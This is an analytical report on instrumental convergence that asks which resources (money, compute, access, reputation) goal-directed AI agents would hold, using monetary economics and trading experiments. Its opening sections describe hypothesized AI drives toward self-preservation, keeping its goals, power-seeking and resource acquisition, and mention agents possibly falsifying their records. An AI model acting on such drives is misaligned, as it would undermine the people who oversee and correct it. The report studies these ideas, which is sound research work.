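# Which resources goal-directed AI agents would converge on holding

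## The question and the terms it needs

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a step towards something else. For example, a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips and a machine whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi both need electricity, both stop working if someone switches them off, and both would achieve more with more hardware. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, care about the thesis because it lets them make some predictions about a system whose goals nobody knows.

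"Resources" appear on nearly every list of convergent means, and the word covers matter, energy, money, computers, and influence over people. If an agent could keep only one of these for a year, the instrumental convergence thesis in its usual form gives no way to predict which one it would keep. Economists who study money have worked on a similar question about people for more than a century: why traders who want quite different things often end up holding the same asset.

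### What Omohundro and Bostrom predicted

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves, improve themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. A drive in this sense is a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and argued that having more of them helps with almost any goal.

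A later example adds money to this list of physical resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagined a robot whose only aim is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it would also benefit from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Money helps the robot only because others will accept it as payment, since the robot cannot compute with it or build anything out of it.

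The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard formulation. According to Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, there are several things whose attainment would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, across a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them, an inference some philosophers reject, among them Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, who observes that money would help with many goals of a person who still would not rob a bank. Bostrom names five such means:

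1. Self-preservation, since an agent that still exists can keep working on its goal.
2. Goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would work for something else.
3. Cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning leads to better decisions.
4. Technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values.
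5. Resource acquisition.

Bostrom's list of resources is close to Omohundro's physical list, with computation added. He argues that an agent with mature technology could turn space, matter and free energy into something that serves almost any goal, including faster thinking, backup systems and defences. He adds that the argument is weaker for an agent that lacks the technology to acquire resources easily or to turn raw resources into useful infrastructure, because gathering more may not be worth the effort. The same may be true for an agent among rivals of similar strength. Every AI agent now in use faces such limits to some degree, so which resources it would choose depends on what it can do with them now.

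### Where the prediction runs out

Later writers lengthened the list without ranking it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) lists money, material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labor and social influence. An agent could stockpile material goods, but for skilled labor and social influence it would have to pay or persuade people. Carlsmith treats all of these as forms of power, defined roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, likewise define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and use money as their example.

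The phrase "in a given environment" matters because different resources are useful in different environments. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them, but both teams learned to take control of the boxes and ramps. The hiders also learned to lock away ramps they had no direct use for, because seekers could use them to climb over the defences. Boxes and ramps were resources in that world and money would have been worthless, which nobody could have worked out from the players' goals alone.

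The mathematical versions of the thesis also don't specify which resources agents would converge on holding. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe made of separate regions. At each step the agent assigns resources from a common pool to the regions, and each region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Extra resources never hurt, because they can only add to the available actions, so the agent will take any action that enlarges its pool unless its utility function (a numerical score over outcomes) gives it a specific reason to refrain.

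The result is sound, but "resource" in it can mean anything that makes an action possible, such as energy, a machine, or a technique. Resources the agent leaves unassigned also carry over intact to the next step. They don't decay, cost nothing to store, and are never revoked. A bank balance and a rented server differ in exactly these respects, so the model gives no basis for predicting which one an agent would hold.

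Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, addresses the problem more directly and proves that part of it has no general solution. Tarsney considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one position improves the agent's prospects whatever its goals are, almost every such agent will choose it. Tarsney suggests that having more of an "all-purpose" resource such as money, energy or compute might put an agent in such a position, but concedes that this is a considerable idealization.

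Real choices mostly involve trade-offs, and there the prediction can fail. Tarsney's proof works for any number of outcomes; take ten. One option, call it the veto, lets the agent rule out any single outcome and then gives an equal chance of the other nine. Another option, call it the boost, lets the agent raise any single outcome to a chance of one in four and leaves each of the others at one in twelve. Now compare two kinds of agent:

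- An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers the veto. It gets a good outcome for certain, against eleven chances in twelve with the boost.
- An agent that cares about one outcome only prefers the boost. It gets that outcome with a chance of one in four, against one in nine with the veto.

Which option more agents choose depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of their goals. Tarsney concludes that no ranking of every possible situation can predict what a random agent is more likely to choose. This may well apply to the choice between a sum of money and a login to a laboratory's equipment, so predicting it would require facts about the agents' goals, their surroundings, or the two resources.

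More specific predictions are riskier. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that "acquire resources" is a much safer prediction than "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes". Showing that something would help with most goals is not enough, because an alternative might help more. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one, so nobody should predict that travellers converge on the expensive ticket. Similarly, anyone who predicts that AI agents would hold money has to compare it with the other things they could hold, not just show that it is useful.

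### Agents and holdings

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected contribution to an outcome it is pursuing. It can have any architecture, a point Omohundro makes about neural nets, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. It also doesn't have to be a perfect expected-utility maximizer like the one in Tarsney's proof. Carlsmith requires only that a system make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, even if it does so only in some circumstances. That standard is enough for this report, and it includes systems that people actually build.

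Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, describe the commercial aim as building agents that take a general instruction, then plan and transact by themselves. Their example is an instruction to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform. An agent that followed it would be goal-directed, but it would be poor evidence for instrumental convergence because its user told it to get money. Evidence has to come from agents that pursue some other goal and gather money, compute, or other resources along the way.

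A holding is something an agent keeps for later, such as a charged battery, rather than something it is using now, such as the current running through a processor. An agent that holds a resource gives up what it could do with that resource now. Arbital notes that a paperclip maximizer that also valued resources for their own sake might keep matter and energy it could be turning into paperclips. An agent without that extra value has to expect some later benefit from every holding. Agents might therefore all use a resource without holding it, just as nearly every household uses electricity but few keep a week's supply.

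### Liquidity and generality of use

A resource can be useful for almost any goal in two ways, which the literature on instrumental convergence tends not to distinguish. The first is liquidity, which is how quickly and with how little loss an owner can exchange the resource for other things (the economist Carl Menger called it saleability). The second is generality of use, which is how many different goals the resource serves without being exchanged.

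A resource's liquidity is separate from its versatility. A banknote is highly liquid, since shops accept it at once and at face value, but the paper itself is good for almost nothing. Electricity drives motors, lamps, furnaces and computers, yet a household that has bought too much of it can neither store it cheaply nor easily resell it. A building permit has neither property. It allows one building on one plot, and the owner has no market in which to sell it separately from the land. Some goods, such as diesel, have both properties to a fair degree. Diesel runs tractors, trucks and generators, and a neighbour will buy it.

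Liquidity comes in degrees, and it involves time as well as price. A house that would fetch $400,000 after three months on the market might fetch $340,000 from someone who can pay this week. The house is much less liquid for an owner who needs the money by Friday, and so loses $60,000, than for one who can wait and lose little.

Generality of use depends on technology and on the goals in question, while liquidity depends on other agents and what they will accept. Bostrom argues that matter and free energy could serve almost any goal. An agent converts them by physical processing, so the argument works even for an agent alone in the universe. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, has to exchange its money for what it needs, which requires a seller who also wants money. A solitary agent could use banknotes only as paper.

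### The candidates and the hypothesis

Four candidates cover most of what an AI agent could plausibly hold today.

Money is whatever others generally accept as payment, whether cash, a bank balance or a digital token. Hadfield and Koh observe that lawmakers would have to create a legal regime for AI agents to own money in their own names.

Compute is the capacity to run computations. An agent can hold it as chips, rented hours or credit with a provider. It is an unusual resource for a software agent because the agent itself runs on it.

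Access is the permission or ability to use something another party controls, such as an account, a tool or a task queue. Hadfield and Koh suggest that some agents may be allowed to work only on approved platforms, in which case admission to those platforms would be worth having.

Reputation is what others believe about an agent based on its record, and it affects the terms they offer that agent. Hadfield and Koh say agents might trade their records in a market, and warn that agents might erase or falsify them if record-keeping is not robust.

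The liquidity hypothesis is that agents with different goals would hold the same resources because those resources are the most liquid. This is both a prediction about what agents will hold and an explanation of why. If agents with different goals all kept spare chips only to run their own programs, the prediction of convergence would be correct, but liquidity would not be the reason for it.

Five tests, the same for every candidate, help to separate the forecast from the explanation.

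1. *Range of direct uses.* How many different final goals does the holding serve without any exchange? This measures generality of use. A holding that scores high here could attract many agents even if they had no way to sell it.
2. *Cost and delay of conversion.* How much value does the owner lose, and how long does the owner wait, when turning the holding into whatever a goal requires?
3. *Durability.* How much of the holding's value remains after a month or a year in which the owner does nothing with it? Fruit rots, and a concert ticket is worthless the morning after the concert.
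4. *Transferability.* Can the owner pass the holding to someone else at all, and does it work as well in the new hands? This differs from the cost of conversion. A used wedding dress changes hands easily but at a heavy loss, whereas a driving licence does not change hands at any price.
5. *Security against seizure or revocation.* Who can take the holding away or cancel it, and how hard would that be? Omohundro lists theft and domination beside trade as ways in which a system might get what others have, so the risk comes from other agents as well as from courts and service providers.

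The farmer's tank of diesel does well on some of these tests and poorly on others. Diesel has many direct uses on a farm but few in an office. It sells within a day or so at a modest discount, keeps for perhaps a year, and works as well in the neighbour's tractor as in the farmer's own. It is also easy to steal, since a thief with a hose can take it overnight.

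## Why traders come to accept the same asset

People usually accept a banknote only because others will accept it later, whereas a neighbour who buys a farmer's spare diesel wants it for a tractor. The banknote's liquidity therefore depends on a habit that many traders share, and it isn't obvious why traders who want different things would share one. The best-known explanations are Carl Menger's prose argument from 1892 and a mathematical model that the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright published in 1989.

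### The trouble with barter

Barter needs a double coincidence of wants. In *Liquidity*, a survey of modern monetary theory, Lagos, Rocheteau and Wright (2017) define a meeting between two people as a coincidence if one likes what the other has, and a double coincidence if each likes what the other has. An economics lecturer may well want a baker's bread, but few bakers want an economics lecture in return.

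Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2015) give a rough estimate of how much more often people can trade when they all accept the same token. Suppose an economy has 100 goods, and each person makes one of them and wants one of them, at random. When two people meet, each has a 1 in 100 chance of wanting the other's good, so barter succeeds in about 1 meeting in 10,000. Now suppose that half of the people carry a worthless token instead of a good, and that everyone accepts the token. In half of all meetings, one person has a token and the other has a good, and the token holder wants that good 1 time in 100. Trade now succeeds in about 1 meeting in 200, 50 times as often as with barter.

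Barter can fail even when the traders have, between them, what everyone wants. In *On the Origin of Money*, Menger (1892) described three people: A wants B's good, B wants C's, and C wants A's. A three-way exchange would satisfy all of them, but no two can make a trade that both want, so under pure barter they usually don't trade.

### Menger's argument

Menger wanted to explain why people give up useful goods for "little metal disks" that seem to have no use. He looked for an explanation in the choices individual traders make for their own benefit. He doubted the traditional answer, which he traced back to Plato and Aristotle, that a law or a general agreement had turned the disks into money. Somebody should have recorded such an important event, especially if it happened in many places, but he knew of no reliable record.

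He began with the observation that goods differ in saleability, his word for liquidity. A person who buys something and tries to sell it again at once, in the same market, nearly always loses money. On corn or cotton the loss may be a few pence on the whole sum. A merchant who has to unload a large stock of silk gives up a considerable percentage, and the owner of astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts does far worse. Menger noted that the smaller the gap between a good's buying price and its selling price, the more saleable it usually is. (Traders now call this gap the bid–ask spread, and they still use it to measure liquidity.)

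From there the argument takes four steps.

1. A trader brings something hard to sell to market, such as a set of surgical instruments. Nobody who has what she wants also wants surgical instruments.
2. Someone offers her cattle. She has no use for cattle, but more people at the market want cattle than want surgical instruments, so taking them improves her chances of getting what she came for.
3. A few perceptive traders notice this before the rest and do well out of it. Others see their success and copy them.
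4. As more people accept cattle in order to pass them on, cattle become easier still to sell. Eventually a person with cattle can count on getting anything in the market at a normal price, while everyone else has to exchange their goods for cattle first.

The argument depends on the second step. The trader gains from taking the cattle even if nobody yet thinks of cattle as money, because she only needs them to be easier to sell than what she has. So the process can start without anyone planning it or agreeing to anything.

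Cattle are easy to sell at first because many people want them for milk, meat and leather. At this stage, the goods with the widest range of uses are largely the same as the most liquid ones. Cattle become more liquid than their direct uses would explain only later, when people accept them mainly to pass them on. An observer who saw traders converge on cattle early in this process could not easily tell whether the cause was their range of uses or their liquidity.

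Menger gave a long list of circumstances that make a good saleable. In condensed form, they are:

- *Demand.* Many people want the good, want more of it than they have, and can afford to pay.
- *Scarcity.* The supply is small compared with that demand.
- *Divisibility.* Sellers can match the quantity that each buyer wants.
- *Portability.* The good costs little to carry for its value, and people want it in many places.
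- *Durability.* It keeps well, storage is cheap, and the need for it is steady.
- *Organised markets.* Buyers meet regularly, and speculators stand ready to buy in between.
- *Freedom from restriction.* Few laws or customs limit who may trade it, move it or keep it.

Gold and silver do well on all of these. Menger added that they are uniform, and that with a little practice people can recognise them by their colour, weight and ring. But he did not think they had to become money everywhere, and noted that cattle, skins, cubes of tea, slabs of salt and cowrie shells had served as money in other times and places.

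Menger's list omits theft. The qualities that make gold easy to carry and sell also make it worth stealing, so a holding can cost very little to convert and still be hard to secure.

### A model with three goods

Menger's argument leaves some questions open. Whether a trader gains by accepting a good depends on what all the other traders are doing, and he had no way to work that out exactly. Kiyotaki and Wright built a very small economy in which they could, and described it in *On money as a medium of exchange* (1989). They numbered their goods 1, 2 and 3. The model is easier to follow with salt, cloth and fish in place of the numbers:

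- Weavers make cloth and want salt.
- Fishers catch fish and want cloth.
- Salt makers make salt and want fish.

This is Menger's ring of three people, with the same large number of traders in each position. Each trader can store one unit of one good at a time. Storage has a cost in every period, lowest for salt, higher for cloth and highest for fish. In each period, traders meet in random pairs and swap goods only if both agree. A trader who obtains the good he or she wants consumes it and immediately makes a new unit of his or her own product. Nobody can buy on credit, because the traders are strangers and keep no records of one another.

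In *Money Search*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Guerrieri (2009) explains why traders face only one hard decision about when to trade and when to consume. Traders who would rather hold some other good than the one they want to consume would never part with it, and would bear the burden of storing it forever. If consumption is enjoyable enough, that makes no sense, so all traders accept the good they want and consume it immediately. The hard decision is whether to swap their own product for the remaining good, which they neither make nor want to consume. Traders who do this are using that good as a medium of exchange.

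Kiyotaki and Wright found two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no trader could do better by changing only their own choices.

In the *fundamental equilibrium*, traders compare the goods they don't want to consume by storage cost alone. Fishers swap fish for salt whenever they can, since salt is cheaper to store. Weavers refuse fish, and salt makers refuse cloth. A fisher first swaps fish for a unit of salt with a salt maker, who eats the fish. Later the fisher swaps the salt for cloth with a weaver, and each consumes what they receive. Salt, the cheapest good to store, is the money in this economy, and the fishers are its middlemen.

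In the *speculative equilibrium*, weavers also accept fish, so salt and fish both circulate as money. Fish is the most expensive good to store, and weavers never eat it. But salt makers want fish and always have salt, so a weaver who holds fish can get salt from any salt maker she meets.

Kehoe, Kiyotaki and Wright (1993), in *More on money as a medium of exchange*, and Guerrieri give the same figures for what each group holds once the economy has settled down:

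| Equilibrium | Weavers | Fishers | Salt makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | cloth 100% | fish 50%, salt 50% | salt 100% |
| Speculative | cloth 70.7%, fish 29.3% | fish 41.4%, salt 58.6% | salt 100% |

In the fundamental equilibrium, half the fishers hold fish and half hold salt, because a fisher is equally likely to switch in either direction. In each period, a fisher with fish has a one-in-three chance of meeting a salt maker and switching to salt. A fisher with salt has the same chance of meeting a weaver and trading for cloth, after which he consumes the cloth and holds fish again.

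### When a costlier good circulates

Which goods traders come to accept depends on the weavers, the only group that has to choose between cheap storage and quick resale. As Lagos and colleagues explain, fishers get both by taking salt, which is cheaper to store than fish and easier to trade for what they want. Salt makers already have the best good to hold.

A weaver with cloth can get salt only from a fisher who happens to be holding some. A weaver with fish can get it from any salt maker. She should accept fish if

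c(fish) − c(cloth) < βu × (chance of getting salt with fish − chance of getting salt with cloth)

Here c is the cost of storing a good for one period, u is the enjoyment from consuming, and β is a discount factor that converts next period's enjoyment into its value today. Both chances are per period.

Suppose βu is 60. If the other weavers refuse fish, half of the fishers have salt, so a weaver with cloth has a 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 chance of getting salt. With fish, her chance would be 1/3. The difference is 1/6, and 1/6 of 60 is 10, so she should refuse fish only if it costs at least 10 more per period to store than cloth does.

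If the other weavers accept fish, some of them are holding fish and have no cloth to sell. Fishers with salt therefore take longer to trade it away, and 58.6% of fishers have salt at any time. A weaver with cloth now has a chance of about 0.195, compared with 0.333 for a weaver with fish. The advantage of fish shrinks to 0.138, which is worth about 8.3.

Three sets of storage costs show what follows. In each of them, salt costs 1 per period and cloth costs 2.

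- *Fish costs 13.* The extra cost of fish is 11, more than it could be worth to any weaver. Weavers refuse it, and the equilibrium is fundamental.
- *Fish costs 7.* The extra cost is 5, less than the 8.3 that fish is worth even when all weavers accept it. Weavers accept it, and the equilibrium is speculative.
- *Fish costs 11.* The extra cost is 9. If all weavers refused fish, each of them would gain by accepting it, since it would be worth 10. If all of them accepted it, each would gain by refusing, since it would be worth only 8.3.

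In the last case, there is no steady equilibrium in which all weavers make the same choice every time. Kehoe and colleagues showed that there is a steady equilibrium in which weavers accept fish with some probability, and their formula gives about 49% for these costs. Equivalently, about 49% of weavers could always accept fish while the rest never do.

Stronger wants have the same effect as lower storage costs. QuantEcon's online lecture *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* points out that raising the weavers' enjoyment of salt far enough turns a fundamental equilibrium into a speculative one. In the first example, where the storage cost of fish is 13, this happens once βu reaches about 80. The weavers then lose so much by waiting that they accept the storage cost.

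The weavers' choice is the clearest small example of the liquidity hypothesis. A weaver who holds fish has no use for it and pays extra to keep it. She holds it only because she can exchange it sooner for what she wants.

The weaver's reason to stock fish depends on traders meeting at random, though. In a version of the model described by Lagos and colleagues, traders choose their partners, and the outcome is the fundamental one when the groups are equal in size. Fishers collect salt from salt makers in one period and deliver it to weavers in the next, so weavers gain nothing by stocking fish. Economists have proved this only for a special case, but it suggests that an AI agent able to look up the right trading partner at any moment would have less reason to hold a liquid asset than one that cannot.

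### More than one asset can win

Storage costs and wants mostly determine which goods circulate in the arrangement of salt, cloth and fish above, but they don't in another economy that Kiyotaki and Wright studied, called Model B. There, the three groups make the same goods as before but want different ones: fishers want salt, salt makers want cloth, and weavers want fish. Salt still has the lowest storage cost.

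As Guerrieri reports, a fundamental equilibrium always exists in Model B. Salt and cloth circulate in it. For some storage costs, however, the same economy also has a speculative equilibrium, in which cloth and fish circulate and salt does not. Two groups keep it going between them:

- Weavers refuse salt, because salt makers who have obtained fish won't give it up for salt.
- Salt makers swap their salt for fish, because weavers, who always have cloth, will take fish for it but not salt.

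Each group is doing the best it can, given what the other does. If both changed their behaviour together, they could reach the fundamental equilibrium with salt as money. To predict the outcome, a researcher would need to know what the traders already accept, as well as every trader's wants, skills and storage costs.

Other results agree that a low storage cost helps a good become widely accepted but doesn't guarantee it. In *Existence of Steady States With Positive Consumption in the Kiyotaki-Wright Model* (1991), S. Rao Aiyagari and Neil Wallace extended the model to any number of goods. They proved that there is always a steady state in which everyone accepts a good with the lowest storage cost, but other steady states may also exist. In *Does and Should a Commodity Medium of Exchange Have Relatively Low Storage Costs?* (1999), Renero constructed one in which the goods with higher storage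 costs are more widely accepted. When storage costs are nearly equal, everyone is better off in that steady state than in the alternatives where goods with lower storage costs circulate widely.

When the obstacle to trade is instead the difficulty of judging quality, an asset's merits can determine whether traders accept it. *A Walrasian Theory of Money and Barter* (Banerjee and Maskin, 1996) models an economy in which every good comes in two qualities, and traders can judge quality only for the goods they make or consume themselves. The only good that serves as the medium of exchange is the one whose two qualities differ least, because a trader who accepts it loses the least from getting the worse version. This fits Menger's remark that people can recognise gold and silver easily. It also means that the multiple outcomes in Model B come from the particular difficulties its traders face,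 so we should not expect them in every market.

All of this makes it harder to predict which asset traders would accept in an economy starting from nothing, but it may make it easier to predict what a new trader will accept in an existing economy. The new trader can see what others accept and usually does best to accept it too, whatever its goals. An AI agent that starts to buy and sell today doesn't have to work out which asset would make the best money, because the people and firms it deals with already use one.

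### A worthless token can win

Kiyotaki and Wright also gave their traders a token that nobody can consume and that costs nothing to store. Money like this, which has no use of its own and which no issuer promises to redeem for anything useful, is called *fiat money*. Modern banknotes are the standard example.

Guerrieri describes two possible outcomes, each produced by a self-fulfilling expectation. If traders expect that nobody will accept the token in future, it is worth nothing to them now, so they refuse it. If they expect everyone to accept it, they take it over any good they don't want to consume, because it is the easiest thing to store and pass on.

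Lagos and colleagues work with a simpler economy in which it is possible to calculate how much a token's own qualities matter. Traders there make goods on the spot and can carry one token at most. Suppose that:

- each trader meets one other trader per period, and wants what that trader makes 1 time in 10;
- half of the traders have a token;
- making a good costs the seller 1, and consuming it is worth 3 to the buyer;
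- traders discount the future at 5% per period.

With these numbers, a seller who expects others to accept tokens will accept them too, even if a token costs up to 0.05 per period to hold. An asset that pays its owner 0.04 per period forever is worth 0.8 today at a 5% discount rate. This is less than the 1 it costs to make a good, so a seller who expects other sellers to refuse the asset will refuse it too. Because acceptance depends on these expectations, a token that loses money could be the currency of one economy while sellers in an identical economy refuse an asset that pays a steady income.

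Lagos and colleagues call the value of fiat money tenuous because there is always an equilibrium in which the token is worthless. They also call it robust, since people can still accept the token in equilibrium when it has small disadvantages. Kiyotaki and Wright had proved something similar in *A Contribution to the Pure Theory of Money* (1989), where fiat money can keep its value despite transaction costs, storage costs and taxes on its use.

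A large enough disadvantage can stop some traders from accepting an asset. In *A Dynamic Analysis of Nash Equilibria in Search Models with Fiat Money*, Bonetto and Iacopetta (2018) added government agents who confiscate tokens from random holders, as a simple way to represent inflation. When the risk of confiscation is high enough, some traders keep goods in storage instead of accepting tokens. Bonetto and Iacopetta also cite a real example from an economics textbook. In the late 1980s, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, some people in Moscow preferred to be paid in cigarettes rather than rubles.

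Acceptance can also be partial. Bonetto and Iacopetta found that an economy moving toward full acceptance of the token may pass through a period in which only some traders take it. Babutsidze, Bonetto and colleagues (2023), in *Money, Inflation, and Trading Behavior*, calculated what partial acceptance looks like in the original three-good economy. At high inflation, fishers who hold salt refuse to swap it for tokens because they would rather pay for storage than risk the inflation tax. Weavers may then stop accepting fish, because fishers now hold more salt and weavers can get it from them directly in exchange for cloth. So a threat to the security of one asset can change which other assets people are willing to hold. With the paper's parameters, a rise in inflation from 0 to 8% lowers total welfare by about a third.

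Fiat money is a useful case for the liquidity hypothesis because direct use can't explain why anyone holds it. People may hold cattle, by contrast, for milk, or computer chips to run programs.

### Did money begin this way?

Many historians, sociologists and anthropologists think that Menger's story is false as history. Ferraciolli and Araújo (2025), in *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money*, review their objections. Critics such as the sociologist Geoffrey Ingham and the anthropologist David Graeber complain that economists treat money as a solution to the inconvenience of barter without regard to the historical record. These critics favour two other accounts, which are compatible with each other:

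- *Credit theories* hold that money began as a way to record and settle debts. Ingham describes it as a system of promises to pay. In his view its essential functions are to provide a unit for accounts and a means of paying what one owes, and its use in exchange is secondary.
- *State theories* hold that money began with authority. Rulers demanded taxes in tokens that they themselves approved, and people needed the tokens in order to pay.

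The objection has some force against Menger, who did make a historical claim. He wrote that money began as a social institution, not as a creation of the state. His main evidence against the rival view was that nobody had recorded a law establishing money. But this is weak evidence, because money may have begun before people kept many records.

*Scale Invariance, Bounded Rationality and Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2009) points out that the Kiyotaki–Wright model establishes that economies with money can exist, but not how a barter economy would turn into one. It also observes that fiat money seems always to have followed a commodity money or begun as something convertible into a commodity such as gold. Traders therefore do not seem to have started by accepting worthless tokens just because they expected others to accept them.

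The usual reply is that the argument explains how money *can* arise and what keeps people accepting it, whatever happened historically. This claim is much weaker than Menger's, but it still supports a prediction about agents that join an economy where money already exists. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because the wholesaler will accept it in turn, whether the first coins came from merchants or from tax collectors.

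The state theory also fits the model better than the dispute between the two camps suggests. In the model, a token can be worthless or universally accepted, and its own properties don't determine which. If a government accepts its own tokens for taxes, every taxpayer has a reason to want some, so every trader has a reason to expect that others will take them. Menger himself acknowledged that legislation could create a medium of exchange, and that reliable state coinage had made gold and silver more saleable.

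The credit theory is harder to set aside, because it implies that holding money means holding someone else's promise. A bank balance is a bank's promise, and its value to the holder depends on whether a court would enforce that promise. Menger's traders could keep a cow or a bag of salt without anyone recognizing their ownership. An AI agent without legal standing can't be sure of keeping a bank balance, even if everyone else readily accepts its payments.

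## Whether people and programs converge on one asset in experiments

Traders in the Kiyotaki–Wright model know from the start how everyone else behaves, whereas real traders have to learn this from their trades. Since 1990, economists have put people and computer programs into copies of the salt, cloth and fish economy, and into other small economies, to see whether they come to accept the same asset.

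### People in the salt, cloth and fish economy

Ochs and Duffy (1999), in *Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange*, tested the model on volunteers. Duffy (2000), in *Learning to Speculate*, describes one of the main versions of the experiment. Each session had 18 or 24 people, divided equally into weavers, fishers and salt makers, who traded by the model's rules. Players earned 100 points whenever they got the good they wanted. Each round, they lost 1 point for storing salt, 4 for cloth and 9 for fish. After each round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing. A session lasted about 100 rounds over about ten games. Each player's points from one randomly chosen game determined their chance of winning $10.

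With these numbers, weavers should accept fish. The 90% chance of continuing acts as the discount factor, so βu is 90. Holding fish instead of cloth is worth 15 points per round to a weaver if the other weavers refuse fish and 12.4 if they all accept it, while fish costs only 5 points more to store.

In five sessions with 108 people, however, weavers offered cloth for fish in only 23% of their opportunities in the first half and 37% in the second half. The second-half rate ranged from 18% to 65% across sessions. By the end, few weavers were still switching between accepting and refusing fish. Some had never accepted it, while others had started early and mostly continued.

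Fishers offered fish for salt about 95% of the time, which looks like strong convergence on a medium of exchange. Their reason is hard to infer from these trades, because salt is both cheap for them to store and quick to resell. The weavers, who had to choose between cheap storage and quick resale, mostly chose cheap storage. Ochs and Duffy concluded that players relied mainly on what had paid off for them before, and much less on how easily they could sell each good.

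Duffy built this finding into a computer program. Each artificial trader has a running total for each of the two goods it can store. When the trader exchanges a good for the one it wants, the program adds the gain to that good's total. When an exchange fails, the program subtracts what the trader would have gained by holding the other good. The chance that a weaver with cloth refuses fish is then

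e^x / (1 + e^x)

where x is the total for cloth minus the total for fish. If the totals are equal, the chance is 50%, and if cloth is ahead by 2, it is 88%. A weaver who does well with cloth early on will therefore rarely try fish, and so has few chances to discover that fish is better.

Duffy used the program to look for conditions that would encourage more speculation, and tried two of them on people. The first had fewer fishers and more salt makers, so weavers more often met someone who wanted fish. In the second, the computer played all the fishers and salt makers. It always followed the equilibrium strategy, and the experimenters told the weavers what that strategy was. The table shows how often weavers offered cloth for fish in each half of a session.

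| Version | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 23%, then 37% | 19%, then 32% |
| Fewer fishers, more salt makers | 46%, then 64% | 40%, then 67% |
| Computer plays the other two groups | 69%, then 71% | 62%, then 73% |

The two new versions had only two sessions each, with 36 people in the first and 16 in the second, so the percentages could easily change with more data. Still, both changes seem to have helped. The weavers in the last row didn't have to guess what fishers and salt makers would do, yet they still refused fish 29% of the time in the second half. Uncertainty about other traders therefore explains only part of the reluctance to speculate.

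The low stakes may explain some of the rest. Speculating was worth about 7 to 10 points per round after storage costs, and points only improved a player's chance of winning $10. Weavers might have speculated more for larger rewards.

Convergence on a good that costs little to store seems easier to reproduce. *A Search-Theoretic Classroom Experiment with Money* (Hazlett, 2003) adapts the game for teaching and reports that students start using one of the goods as a medium of exchange without anyone suggesting it.

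### Worthless tickets among strangers

Salt, cloth and fish all have a direct use for someone, so economists have also run experiments with worthless tokens.

Camera and Casari (2014), in *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange*, put 80 students into groups of four. In each round, a computer randomly split each group into pairs and made one member of each pair the seller and the other the buyer. If the seller kept the good, both got 8 points. If the seller gave it to the buyer, the seller got 2 points and the buyer got 20. Nobody knew whom they were paired with, and each round had a 93% chance of being followed by another.

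In theory, money isn't necessary in this game. If everyone would stop giving after seeing a single refusal, one refusal would soon spread to the whole group, and that threat is enough to make giving worthwhile for everyone. But the students without tickets gave only 48.2% of the time.

Half of the students played a version with tickets, electronic tokens that earned nothing and that nobody could redeem. The two buyers in the first round started with two tickets each. Buyers could offer a ticket for the good, and sellers could make their gift conditional on receiving one. Nobody could hold more than two. In about a third of the meetings, no ticket could change hands because the buyer had none or the seller already had two.

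Tickets became money in these groups. When a ticket could change hands, sellers handed over the good 61.4% of the time, and in 99.8% of those cases they received a ticket in return. When no ticket could change hands, they handed it over only 12.5% of the time. The overall rate was 46.8%, about the same as when the experiment had no tickets.

So the students converged on a common asset without becoming better off on average. With tickets, students who gave at least 40% of the time earned more than similar students in the groups without tickets, and those who gave less often earned less. Camera and Casari suggest that tickets also made it simpler to punish a refusal, because a seller who refuses gets no ticket and the rest of the group can continue as before.

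The students seem to have thought at least one step ahead. When a ticket could change hands, sellers with no tickets gave 69.8% of the time, but sellers who already had one gave only 49.0% of the time. This makes sense if they wanted tickets to spend, since the second ticket would take longer to use than the first. Sellers who already had two gave only 15.0% of the time, even to buyers with tickets. The number of tickets a seller had shouldn't matter if sellers were instead rewarding buyers with tickets for probably having helped someone. *Money is more than memory* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2015) disputes the view, often found in economic theory, that money is a crude record of who has behaved well.

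This foresight contrasts with the weavers' behaviour in the earlier experiment. One important difference is that a ticket costs nothing to hold, whereas fish costs more to hold than cloth in every round. People held an asset for its liquidity alone when holding it was free, but many refused when it had a cost, even though the liquidity was worth more than twice that cost.

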